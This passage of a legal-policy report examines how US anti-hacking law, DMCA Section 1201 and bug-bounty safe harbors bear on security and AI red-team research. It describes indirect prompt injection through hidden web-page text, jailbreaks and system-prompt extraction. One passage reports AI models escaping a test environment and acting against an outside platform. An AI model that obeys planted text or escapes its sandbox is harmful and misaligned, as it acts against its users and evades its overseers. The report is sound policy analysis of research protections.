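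Suppose she tries an indirect injection by hiding an instruction on her own web page. A stranger's AI assistant reads the page while doing an errand, follows the instruction and sends her a summary of the stranger's email. This is worse than the first test because the victim agreed to nothing. Yet if access means entry, she may not have committed the offence of obtaining information. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, points out that the person who plants the text never passes through a gate, while the assistant passes through each one with the owner's permission.

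On the "off limits" reading, the email is clearly closed to her. But the stranger is the one who accessed it, unintentionally, so prosecutors still have to show that the access was hers. A court might treat the stranger's assistant as a conduit for her actions, a theory that Albert and colleagues raise for poisoned training data and describe as novel. To address this, Khanna proposes extending the Act to cases where someone makes an authorized system act outside its user's objectives. That wording would probably not cover a researcher who tests an assistant on her own account, since she is the user and the test is her objective.

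If the hidden text makes the assistant delete files, the damage offence becomes more relevant. That offence involves transmitting a "program, information, code, or command". It is unclear whether an English sentence counts as one, and whether the person who posted it or the person whose assistant read it transmitted it. One federal court has defined the phrase as something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something, which would cover a prompt. In 2008, a judge in Boston leaned toward a more technical meaning when the local transit authority tried to stop students from giving a conference talk about riding the subway for free, but the parties settled before the judge issued an opinion. Albert and colleagues think courts might also prefer a narrow reading to avoid a conflict with free speech, especially when the prompt is in plain English.

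### What courts have decided so far

No US court appears to have ruled on whether prompt injection violates the CFAA. The question came up in February 2025, when the medical AI company OpenEvidence (2025) sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, under the CFAA and several other laws. OpenEvidence accused Pathway of stealing credentials, impersonating a medical provider in Florida and using dozens of prompt injections to extract information about how the product worked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case and, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences to run its own comparisons.

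OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. A ruling in that case might not help researchers much, because it is between commercial rivals and the claims involve allegedly stolen credentials and a false identity as well as prompts.

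A ruling on AI shopping assistants is relevant to indirect injection. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser includes an assistant that can shop for customers, and argued that the assistant entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. A trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on March 9, 2026. She found that the customers' consent was not enough to authorize access, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

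The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as concluding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed that conclusion as a sound technical reading.

If courts apply the same reasoning to hidden text, the person whose assistant reads it would be the one accessing the mailbox, so whoever planted the text would be harder to prosecute for unauthorized access. But unlike the customers in the Amazon case, who chose to send an assistant shopping, the victim of an injection never asked for the harmful act. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court limited its holding to the facts of the case. The same firm's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means*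 (2026) adds that later cases may depend on whether the user's device or the AI contacts the other company's servers.

### What researchers can rely on

A researcher who gives a false name to a public chatbot, or uses it for a purpose its terms forbid, can now reasonably expect that federal prosecutors will not charge her under the CFAA for that alone. She can be much less sure that they will not charge her for bypassing a filter. Opening another user's data, or continuing after a clear written order to stop, remains legally dangerous. A company's lawyers may also view a test differently from prosecutors. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, it accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use.

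Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have created pressure to apply the CFAA more widely. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and carried out about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in under two days. It argues that a company could be liable for recklessly causing damage if it turns off a model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to rely on the CFAA, consumer-protection rules or a new law. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Security researchers also run agents, sometimes with safeguards turned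 off, so a broad definition of "operator" could include them unless Congress adds an exception for good-faith research.

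## The copy-protection law and the refused exemption for AI research

Unlike the CFAA, which depends on permission, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting past a digital lock on a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 to give legal backing to the locks copyright owners relied on, as perfect copies of music and films were becoming easy to make and share. But the ban also covers the software in cars, phones and voting machines, which researchers often have to unlock before they can examine it.

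Anyone injured by a violation can sue, even if they don't own the copyright. They can claim either their actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026) notes that separate provisions cover trafficking in tools or services for breaking locks.

The Act has a permanent exemption for security testing, but testers need authorization from the computer's owner or operator to use it. Those without authorization can ask for a temporary exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Librarian of Congress may grant these every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of a class of works, or is likely to within the next three years. An exemption lapses unless somebody petitions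 to renew it, and it never covers trafficking in tools. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

### Felten and the music watermarks

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to attack four watermarks, inaudible signals hidden in songs to help players detect unauthorized copies. The group offered up to $10,000 for removing them without spoiling the sound. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that reported defeating all four. The team gave up any claim to the prize, which required a promise of confidentiality, and wrote a paper for a conference in April 2001.

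Shortly before the conference, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten on the initiative's behalf, warning that publishing could expose the team to legal action under the Act. The researchers withdrew the paper. The association then said it had never intended to sue. Felten's team asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. In August, after the industry dropped its objections, they presented the paper at another conference. The court dismissed the case in November 2001 because it saw no live dispute.

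This became the standard example of a chilling effect because a single letter was enough to make the researchers withdraw their paper. They were established academics, the industry had asked people to attack the watermarks, and nobody ever sued them. A draft had already leaked onto the web, so anyone who wanted to strip watermarks from songs could read how. The threat kept the researchers from presenting the paper as planned but did little to stop anybody else from using the attacks. It delayed the paper by only about four months, though, and the publicity probably won it extra readers.

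The court never ruled whether publication was lawful, so later researchers knew little more about that question than Felten had. In 2005, J. Alex Halderman, a graduate student working with Felten, found security holes in copy-protection software that Sony BMG's music CDs installed on customers' computers. Halderman delayed publishing for several weeks to consult lawyers, and another researcher exposed the software in the meantime.

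### How the security exemption grew

Felten and Halderman petitioned for an exemption, and in 2006 the Librarian of Congress allowed researchers to investigate CDs whose copy protection created security flaws. A similar exemption for video games followed in 2010. The first broad exemption came in 2015 and covered most consumer devices, voting machines, cars and implanted medical devices. It required researchers to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting and break no other law.

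In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and the requirement for a controlled setting. In 2021 the Librarian removed the condition that the research not violate other laws. Under that condition, a researcher who violated the CFAA would also have lost her protection under Section 1201. She can still be liable under the CFAA, but that no longer cancels the exemption.

The exemption still applies only to circumvention "solely" for good-faith security research, the same word that worried critics of the Justice Department's charging policy. In 2021 researchers asked the U.S. Copyright Office to delete the word, fearing that it might exclude people who publish their findings or get paid. The Office refused, but it also clarified that neither academic publishing nor employment violates the condition, according to Harley Geiger's remarks at its *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Geiger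 coordinates the Hacking Policy Council, an industry coalition that supports security research. His group was satisfied enough to keep "solely" in its own proposal for AI. Amit Elazari of OpenPolicy, a policy firm, still found the word ambiguous for testers who collect a bounty.

### The request for AI research

The AI proposal began in 2023 with a short petition from Jonathan Weiss to let researchers bypass the controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy expanded it to cover all AI and a longer list of harms, including copyright infringement and sexual imagery. They called this "trustworthiness" research and argued that the security exemption might not protect it, since a model that discriminates doesn't necessarily have a security flaw.

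The Justice Department's computer-crime section agreed. In a letter that Geiger read out at the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing, it wrote that the existing exemption covered many types of AI research but might not extend to work outside security. Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, spoke for a group of academics who also supported the request.

The opponents were trade groups for films, music, video games, news and apps, along with the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They complained that AI was being built into all kinds of products, so the exemption could open disc players, games and streaming services to copying. Michael Ayers, a lawyer for the Blu-ray licensing body, gave the example of a player that uses AI to sharpen the picture. He asked whether the exemption would let a researcher break into the player, and perhaps the disc, to find out whether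 the AI treated people of different races differently. Geiger called this a "brilliant example" of the research the exemption should cover.

Morgan Reed of ACT, the app developers' association, thought bias testing was important but had doubts about the method. Reed argued that companies ought to treat any tester who hasn't contacted them first as a possible attacker. Geiger replied that the exemption would still let companies block anyone they liked and would only remove liability under Section 1201. Reed suggested that researchers contact companies beforehand. Longpre's lab had contacted one AI company and never got an answer, and Longpre doubted that companies could handle thousands of such requests.

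Kevin Li of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, asked whether a jailbreak prompt violates Section 1201. Both sides gave answers that seemed to go against their interests. Geiger, who wanted to protect researchers, argued that it does if the model's safeguards keep the user from a protected work. David Taylor, who represented the DVD body, thought it does not, and compared jailbreaks to cheats that make a video game behave differently without unlocking anything. Ayers was sceptical too. Geiger said that if the law did not cover jailbreaks, the Office should say so in writing.

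### Which techniques count as circumvention

In October 2024, the Register recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian adopted all of her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The Register first narrowed the request to generative AI that researchers use over the internet without the provider's permission, because the supporters' evidence concerned that use. She accepted that this research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright. Her main objection was that it didn't seem to involve bypassing a digital lock.

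Under the Act, a measure "effectively controls access" to a work if people ordinarily have to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Circumventing the measure means decrypting the work, or bypassing, deactivating or otherwise impairing the measure. The U.S. Copyright Office applied both definitions to each technique the supporters described.

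| Technique | Circumvention? | The Register's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using an account in breach of the terms | No | Passwords are locks, but most district courts hold that entering valid credentials does not bypass them |
| Waiting and retrying after reaching a limit on the number of requests | Unlikely | This is closer to obeying the limit than evading it |
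| Changing internet addresses to avoid such a limit | Unlikely | A limit asks users to hold back and does not require them to supply anything to get in |
| Jailbreak prompts | Unlikely | Countless other prompts pass the safeguards, and the system does not appear to process a jailbreak differently |
| Retraining a model in a way that weakens its safeguards | Unlikely | The earlier safety training is probably not a lock, and harmless retraining can weaken it by accident |
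| Hacking the login system | Possibly | A login is a typical lock, but nothing suggested that good-faith researchers would attack one |

The Register's reasoning on jailbreaks matters most for red teaming. She considered filters, hidden instructions and safety training, none of which requires a user to supply anything like a key. In one study she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to get around them. A user who disguises a question about malware as role-play defeats the purpose of the safeguards, but the software processes that prompt like any other. Adding a string of seemingly random characters to a prompt came closest to circumvention, but she doubted that even this qualified.

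### What was stopping the research

The supporters also had to show that they could do the work if Section 1201 did not apply. The Register found that the companies' control over their own systems, rather than the ban, held researchers back. The companies exercised this control through terms of service and account suspensions, which an exemption would not have changed.

Steven Englund, a lawyer for the film, music, game and news groups, had pressed the same point at the U.S. Copyright Office's hearing. Longpre had described how researchers at MIT considered testing a company's AI systems but worried about liability for breaking its terms or replacing a suspended account. Englund took this to mean that the terms had stopped the project, and noted that the Office could not protect anyone from a contract claim. The academics had also submitted an open letter with more than 350 signatures. Englund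 searched it for "circumvention" or "Section 1201" and found neither. Longpre answered that the letter did mention fear of legal reprisal, and that it named no particular statutes because it was written for a community of researchers.

The Register looked for specific projects that researchers had abandoned because of Section 1201 and found none. Most of the published studies that the exemption's supporters cited had tested commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. She said supporters didn't need to produce a threatening letter, but she gave more weight to the lack of examples because a lawsuit over this kind of work looked unlikely to succeed.

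NTIA read the same evidence differently and supported an exemption. It accepted the academics' statements that Section 1201 deterred them independently of any risk to their accounts. It also argued that breaking a user agreement may carry a smaller penalty than violating Section 1201. A researcher might risk a closed account but not a federal copyright claim. If the threat of that claim were removed, she would return to the research even though the terms still forbade her test. This answers the Register's argument about cause well, but it shows only that such researchers could exist. The lack of examples is weak evidence either way, because a researcher who quietly drops an idea leaves no record to cite.

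Ilona Cohen of HackerOne said that testers hired to examine a customer's product sometimes find flaws in the model it is built on, which belongs to another company. Only the customer has agreed to the testing, and Cohen said there had been some concern about whether to report those flaws. Cohen did not say how many reports, if any, testers had held back.

### Did the refusal leave a gap?

For anyone who tests online chatbots with prompts, the refusal may be more useful than the exemption would have been. An exemption has conditions and expires, while a finding that Section 1201 doesn't apply does neither. The finding also answers the question that Geiger wanted answered in writing. The Register worried that granting an exemption could do harm by implying that similar uses without one were illegal. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed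 AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024) that the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

Like *Van Buren*, the finding protects attackers as well as researchers, but that costs little if attackers were ignoring the copyright law anyway.

Researchers may not be able to rely on the finding. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that the law was "unlikely" to apply on the evidence it had received, and a court could disagree. NTIA already disagreed about one of the most common tests in red teaming, which is using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions. It thought this would be circumvention because the model is trained not to reveal them. After *Van Buren*, it is also unclear whether the same test violates the CFAA.

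The reasoning may also not apply to stronger safeguards. If an AI company required users to enter a verified credential before its model would discuss certain subjects, the requirement would look more like a lock than a filter does, because users would have to supply information to get access.

The gap is clearer for AI inside devices. If a researcher decrypts the software on her own phone to find out whether a stranger could fool its face recognition, the security exemption protects her, even though decryption is circumvention by definition. If she decrypts the same software to find out whether it works less well on darker skin, she may have no protection, because she is studying bias. The Register excluded devices from the analysis because the supporters had offered no examples of research on them that the ban had hindered. Ayers's Blu-ray player is also such a device, and Ayers pointed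 out that studying it would mean dealing with encryption.

To narrow the gap, NTIA suggested reading "security flaw" in the existing exemption to include some biased or infringing outputs. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally requested it. She added that this reading wouldn't help most supporters, since the security exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorization, and people who test online models against the provider's wishes have neither. She had "significant reservations" about dropping that requirement because companies would have to pay to run the researchers' queries and some people might abuse the exemption.

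### The 2027 round

The next round opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on August 24. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that on October 28 the Register announced plans to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That one drew "meaningful opposition", so it has to go through the full process again. Any objections to the security research exemption were evidently too weak to require this. Once renewed, the exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

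It is less clear whether anyone asked again for an AI research exemption. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, reports that the Office received 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted them into ten classes. Gayed's partial list of the classes includes captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair, but not AI research. The Office did confirm in its notice that a separate, existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks to compile training data for AI models.

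Supporters of the proposed classes have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents can respond until February 22, 2027, and final replies are due a month later. If AI research is not among the ten classes, the earliest it could get an exemption on the normal schedule is October 2030, unless Congress acts first.

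## What researchers gave up: an experiment, a survey and 36 interviews

The Copyright Office was repeating an old demand when it looked for projects that researchers had abandoned because of Section 1201. In 2014 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed an exemption for security research, arguing that the exemption's supporters had offered very little evidence that anyone was declining to test products. It added that almost all software companies already had careful processes for working with outsiders. In 2017, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues published *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, one of the first attempts to check such claims with numbers, using an experiment on companies and a survey of researchers.

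### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher with written consent from a product's maker is in a much stronger position if the maker later sues. Few researchers seem to ask for consent, perhaps because a refusal could put the project at risk. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recruited four established researchers to ask for it. Two were academics, a tenured professor and a more junior one at another university. The other two worked independently, one in the United States and one in the European Union, and both had spoken at major security conferences.

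The four researchers contacted 75 companies that sold consumer technology in the United States, from start-ups to some of the country's largest corporations. Each email asked for permission to test one product, such as a printer, a drone or a smart home device. About half the emails mentioned the copy-protection law, but mentioning it made no statistically clear difference to the replies. When a company didn't reply, three of the researchers sent a registered letter to its lawyers. The fourth, an independent American researcher, used only email.

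| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Permission without conditions | 2 |
| Permission with conditions | 13 |
| Refusal | 5 |
| Correspondence that faded without a decision | 10 |
| Correspondence that the team ended, usually after a request for a phone call | 6 |
| No reply | 39 |

For the main comparison, the team left out the six exchanges it had ended and 16 companies that never replied and might not have seen the request. Among the other 53, academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independents from 2 of 20. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if companies treated both groups alike (p = 0.028). The gap remains when all 75 companies are included, with permission from 13 of 38 for academics and 2 of 37 for independents. All five refusals went to academics, but only because most companies never answered the independents.

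Status may not explain the whole gap. Of the 33 companies the academics approached, 15 had a published vulnerability disclosure policy, compared with 3 of the 20 the independents approached, and companies with a policy tended to say yes more often. But privately owned companies also tended to say yes more often, and they made up a larger share of the companies the independents approached. Each group had only two researchers, so some companies may have been responding to a particular researcher's reputation.

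Permission usually came with conditions. Twelve of the 15 companies that agreed wanted advance warning of the findings, and one of them asked for written notice at least 60 days before publication. Four wanted editorial control over the report. Two required a non-disclosure agreement, and one of these also demanded full technical details of how the researcher had got past the product's controls. A researcher who signed such an agreement would have avoided the risk of being sued for testing but taken on the risk of being sued for publishing. One approval took eight months.

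It was also hard to find people to run the experiment. Two academics and one independent researcher agreed to take part and then withdrew. Two of the three feared retribution from the companies. They or their staff often dealt with manufacturers, and some of their projects received company money. At least one of the two must have been an academic, so a university post did not remove the fear.

### A survey of 110 researchers

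For the survey, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues emailed 1,369 people who had posted to public mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 gave usable answers. The invitation mentioned "challenges" but not the law. The first questions asked whether respondents had ever passed over a target for any of five reasons: legal concerns, the product being unpopular, the work taking too long, a lack of data, or a lack of computing equipment.

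More than 38% of the 110 respondents agreed that legal concerns had led them to pass over a target. Respondents strongly agreed 1.5 times as often about legal concerns as they did, on average, about the other reasons. But 40 strongly disagreed, which was also slightly above the average for the other reasons. Some researchers seem to give the law a lot of weight and others almost none.

When asked directly, about half of respondents (49%) said they had feared legal action over their research. Of these, 53% had changed or dropped a project as a result, or roughly a quarter of all respondents. About 31% of those who had feared legal action said legal concerns had never made them pass over a target, which Gamero-Garrido and colleagues interpret as going ahead despite the fear. Among all respondents, 22% had received legal threats, and two people had been defendants in court.

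A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had made them pass over a target. Some may have answered carelessly, but both answers can be true, because a researcher who sticks to safe targets has little to fear. A survey that counted only worried people would therefore miss some of those whose choices the law had affected.

In written comments, more than 15 people described giving up on a target. One wrote, "destroyed my notes, and did something else". Others released their findings anonymously, in one case through a journalist. Some resisted, including one who thought a company's threat was meant to scare them into silence and "did the exact opposite", and another who replied that the company was welcome to sue a private person in Russia.

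One respondent avoided the products of companies that threaten researchers. A researcher who does this can test a competitor's product instead, so the total amount of research need not fall. But the companies quickest to threaten researchers will get the least outside scrutiny, and attackers have no similar reason to avoid their products. The harm from legal fear may therefore be concentrated in those companies' products, and a count of active researchers would not reveal it.

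Gamero-Garrido and colleagues conclude that legal risk does not drive most researchers' decisions but does affect a substantial minority. Research on bug bounties has found a similar pattern. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) had 159 bounty hunters rate 54 factors. The hunters rated money and learning as the main benefits, and unresponsive companies and disputes over reports as the biggest problems. Legal safe harbors mattered to them in several contexts, but they were mostly choosing among companies that had invited reports, so they probably faced less legal risk than most testers.

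An industry figure is much higher. PortSwigger reports that 60% of ethical hackers told Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, that they sometimes don't report flaws because they fear prosecution. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in that result, and "sometimes" could include people who have held back only once.

*Under Pressure*, the 2026 survey of 90 researchers and 22 journalists, asked about both legal threats and the fear of threats. About half of the respondents had received a legal threat, and 63% of those people did not retract or change their work. Some who backed down had employers that didn't want a court fight, while others had neither an employer nor a lawyer to defend them. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received one, although this question also covered threats from criminals. Researchers who receive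 a company's letter have done most of the work and have a finding to defend, whereas those who fear a threat can change topics much earlier, when they have little work to lose.

### Thirty-six people who had met legal risk

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight professionals, including lawyers, who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026, after *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's charging policy.

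Participants named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, according to the summary by Pisaniello and colleagues. The CFAA came second, followed by Section 1201, defamation, the UK's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Contract law ranked first because ordinary research often involves a possible breach of a product's terms of service, and some terms restrict both studying the system and reporting the results. A researcher can often design a project to avoid violating anti-hacking and copy-protection law, but she can hardly use an online service without accepting its terms. The ranking shows how often participants named each kind of law, not how much damage it did, and breach of contract alone does not carry a prison sentence.

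Some participants had gone to prison, and *Above the Parapets* reports that courts later overturned the convictions of more than one of them. Most of the harm was less extreme. One researcher withdrew a conference talk under pressure: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Another, who received legal threats over graduate school research, stopped eating and lost weight. Threats did harm even when they had a weak legal basis and the company never followed through. Lawyers could sometimes end a dispute just by replying on the researcher's behalf.

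Some participants did not give up. They felt a duty to report flaws they had found by accident, because the flaws could cause harm if nobody fixed them.

An earlier study by the Center for Democracy & Technology found a similar division. The Center interviewed 20 researchers and hackers, half of them academics, according to its announcement, which Schneier (2018) quotes in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*. Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is* reports that some avoided any product with terms of service, while others thought the terms unenforceable and carried on. Nearly half considered Section 1201 a significant risk. Most of those who mentioned it were sure they could tell when it might apply, but few knew what it then allowed them to do.

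Uncertainty made some of these researchers more careful but did not stop them. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes people who labelled their network scans so that anyone who noticed could see who was responsible and why, and who collected as little data as possible. Some interviewees had mistaken beliefs about legal barriers. Some had avoided projects for ethical reasons, and changing the law would not bring those projects back.

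Clearer rules seem to have only partly reassured researchers. Park and Thomas's participants did not always find the exemption for security research sufficient. They were also unsure whether other improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. No study has compared similar researchers' answers to the same questions before and after a legal change, so it is unclear how many people returned to security research because of *Van Buren* or the 2022 policy.

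### Stockpiled flaws

Some researchers finish the work but keep the flaws they find secret because they fear the legal consequences of reporting them. Park and Thomas call this stockpiling. The practice isn't new. A respondent to the 2017 survey wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade." Attackers may be able to use such a flaw for much of that time. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that flaws unknown to the vendor survive for 6.9 years on average.

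Three of Park and Thomas's participants said outsiders had offered them "life-changing money" for their stockpiled flaws and their silence. They could not always identify who was making the offer. One seriously considered an offer large enough to move their entire family to a better neighbourhood, but said they had turned it down.

These offers add to the adverse selection argument because, if a frightened researcher sells, an honest report is lost and attackers also learn of a flaw they didn't have to find. A company that threatens people who report flaws makes selling more attractive, because the researcher's alternative is to keep quiet about the flaw and earn nothing.

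There is little evidence on how often this happens. The 36 interviews cannot establish disclose.io's claim that stockpiling occurs "at scale", and the paper's recommendations mention disclose.io by name. The interviews could also miss sales, since a researcher who had sold a flaw to a stranger would have good reason not to volunteer.

### Who gives up first

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues describe a system of legal "haves and have-nots", in which companies treat academics better than independent researchers and universities can shield their academics from personal liability. The team suggests that suing a university looks worse than suing an individual, and that companies want to recruit from campuses. Independent researchers have less bargaining power and may have to pay for their own defence.

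Academics are not always safe. Park and Thomas's participants had more negative than positive experiences with their institutions' lawyers, and one warned that those lawyers exist to protect the university. In one case, political pressure led a university to close entire research programmes and lay off staff. People who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Participants who hired their own lawyers were overwhelmingly satisfied, but that option favours people who can afford it.

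Independent researchers are most likely to give up first, followed by academics and then employees of supportive companies. This is an inference from how much protection each group has. The permission experiment measured how companies respond to people who ask, not who stops working, and the 2017 survey did not report its results by type of employer. *Under Pressure* found that, among researchers who had received legal threats, the self-employed were about as likely as the employed to have consulted a lawyer, which is some evidence against a large difference. But a consultation costs far less than a lawsuit, so the two groups could still differ in how long they can withstand legal pressure.

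### How far the numbers can be trusted

Only 8% of the people invited to the 2017 survey gave usable answers. About 42 of these respondents, or 38%, had passed over a target for legal reasons. If nobody who ignored the email had ever done so, the share among everyone invited would be 3%. That is very unlikely, but the survey alone can't rule it out. The neutral invitation probably reduced the risk of overstating the share, because it gave people with a legal grievance no special reason to respond. The choice of mailing lists tended to understate it, because people who had already left the field, or who never published for fear of a lawsuit, would be less likely to appear on a public list.

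*Under Pressure* shows why the wording of a survey invitation matters. It was announced as a survey about threats, and 52% of the researchers who answered had received legal threats, more than double the share in 2017. Threats may have become more common since then, but the survey's organizers acknowledge that people who had been threatened were also more likely to respond.

Park and Thomas's interviews cannot show how common legal trouble is, because everyone in the sample had some experience of it. Park's recruitment notice in *Research on legal risk experiences* also invited people who had only had to think seriously about the law, so the sample was not limited to the worst cases. But the sample still left out anyone who had never given the law much thought, and the survey results suggest that there are many such people. Pisaniello and colleagues say that their data are not quantitatively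 comparable.

Research that nobody started is also hard to detect with any of these methods. People can remember withdrawing a talk, but they may not remember an idea they quickly dismissed, or they may have dismissed it for several reasons. A graduate student who chose a different thesis topic on a supervisor's advice might not know that the law played a part.

None of these studies measured what attackers had given up, so they cannot show whether there was adverse selection, which requires testers to quit at a higher rate than attackers. They also do not show how many testers left the field. A quarter of respondents to the 2017 survey had changed or dropped a project, but most of that group were presumably still doing research.

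### The people who test AI models

No survey appears to measure how often legal fear stops people from testing AI models. The 2017 experiment used consumer devices and software, chosen years before ChatGPT. In Park and Thomas's study, vulnerability research had the longest history of legal risk, while problems were growing fastest in social computing, which includes research used to hold online platforms to account.

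Studies of AI red teamers have focused on other topics. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly to learn what they did and why. *Organization Matters* (2025) used interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China to examine how organizations arrange the work. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work and told some to redact findings. Such cases show that AI researchers face pressure similar to that on security researchers, but not how many people it stops.

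The interviews by Inie and colleagues suggest who might be most exposed. Their participants included staff at Microsoft and Google, but also an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Testing a chatbot takes little equipment or formal training, so it attracts people without an institution behind them. The participants' main motives included curiosity and fun. Someone who tests models for fun gains little from a formal report, so even a small legal risk could outweigh the benefit. But Inie and colleagues recruited first among the people most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, in December 2022 and January 2023. Anyone who was already keeping quiet for fear of the law would have been hard to find that way.

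## Bug bounties and promises not to sue

Most anti-hacking offences depend on whether the owner gave permission, so a company can remove much of the legal uncertainty itself by inviting people to test its systems. A bug bounty is an invitation of this kind that offers payment. Its scope lists the websites, apps or devices that people may test, and its rules of conduct typically require testers to use test accounts, avoid damage and leave other people's data alone. A payment schedule sets the rewards, and a safe harbor clause addresses testers' legal risk.

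Many early programmes left out a safe harbor. In the 2018 talk *The Law and Economics of Bug Bounties*, based on hundreds of sets of terms, Elazari reported that companies usually described the technical scope clearly but often ignored legal authorization. Elazari cited a study of 77 policies on HackerOne in January 2016, of which only 17 included a promise not to take legal action. Under some programmes, submitting a bug counted as accepting a software licence that banned testing, so researchers could breach a contract just by taking part.

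In August 2018, Bugcrowd (2018) announced disclose.io, a project it had started with Elazari to give organizations free template clauses. HackerOne (2022) followed with its Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Computer Weekly reported that GitLab, Yahoo and the travel company Kayak were trying it out.

### Reading a safe harbor clause

The main commitment in HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* is that a company that adopts it considers good-faith security research to be "authorized activity". The disclose.io model has separate lines for anti-hacking and anti-circumvention laws, mainly the CFAA and Section 1201 in the United States. A researcher charged under the CFAA could show the court a page where the system's owner had authorized her work.

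The company then waives any part of its terms of service that conflicts with good-faith research. Without this waiver, a researcher with permission to attack an app could still breach the contract she accepted when she opened her account.

Under the Gold Standard, the company will not sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections on the applications in scope. In return, researchers must make "a good faith effort" to follow the programme's rules. Companies that use the disclose.io text similarly forgive "accidental, good-faith violations" of their policy. Forgiving honest mistakes should reduce the overcaution that Calfee and Craswell's model predicts.

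The Gold Standard protects only research done while the programme is "active", a word it does not define. It may not cover research done while a programme has paused submissions, which could affect many researchers. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an automated testing tool, found that 135 of the 590 programmes it counted on the platform in May 2026 had paused submissions.

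If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that she followed its policy. That could help her defence, but it won't cover her legal costs. Both texts also tell researchers to ask before doing anything they are unsure about.

Neither text specifies who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises that a company should not decide this alone or withdraw protection afterwards, but this advice is in its guidance, not the clause. The disclose.io home page, *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*, describes safe harbor as protecting people who act in good faith "as the recipient defines it". Companies can also change the definition. IBM (2025) requires research to avoid harming IBM as well as individuals and the public, which might let the company argue that an embarrassing report falls outside the policy.

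### Promises a company cannot make

A company can decline to call the police, and its written permission would weaken a charge of unauthorized access, but prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. Even a signed contract may not prevent an arrest. *Research Threats*, an archive of cases kept by disclose.io, describes how the state of Iowa hired the firm Coalfire to test its physical security. In September 2019, a sheriff arrested two Coalfire employees during the job, and the burglary charges against them were not dropped until four months later.

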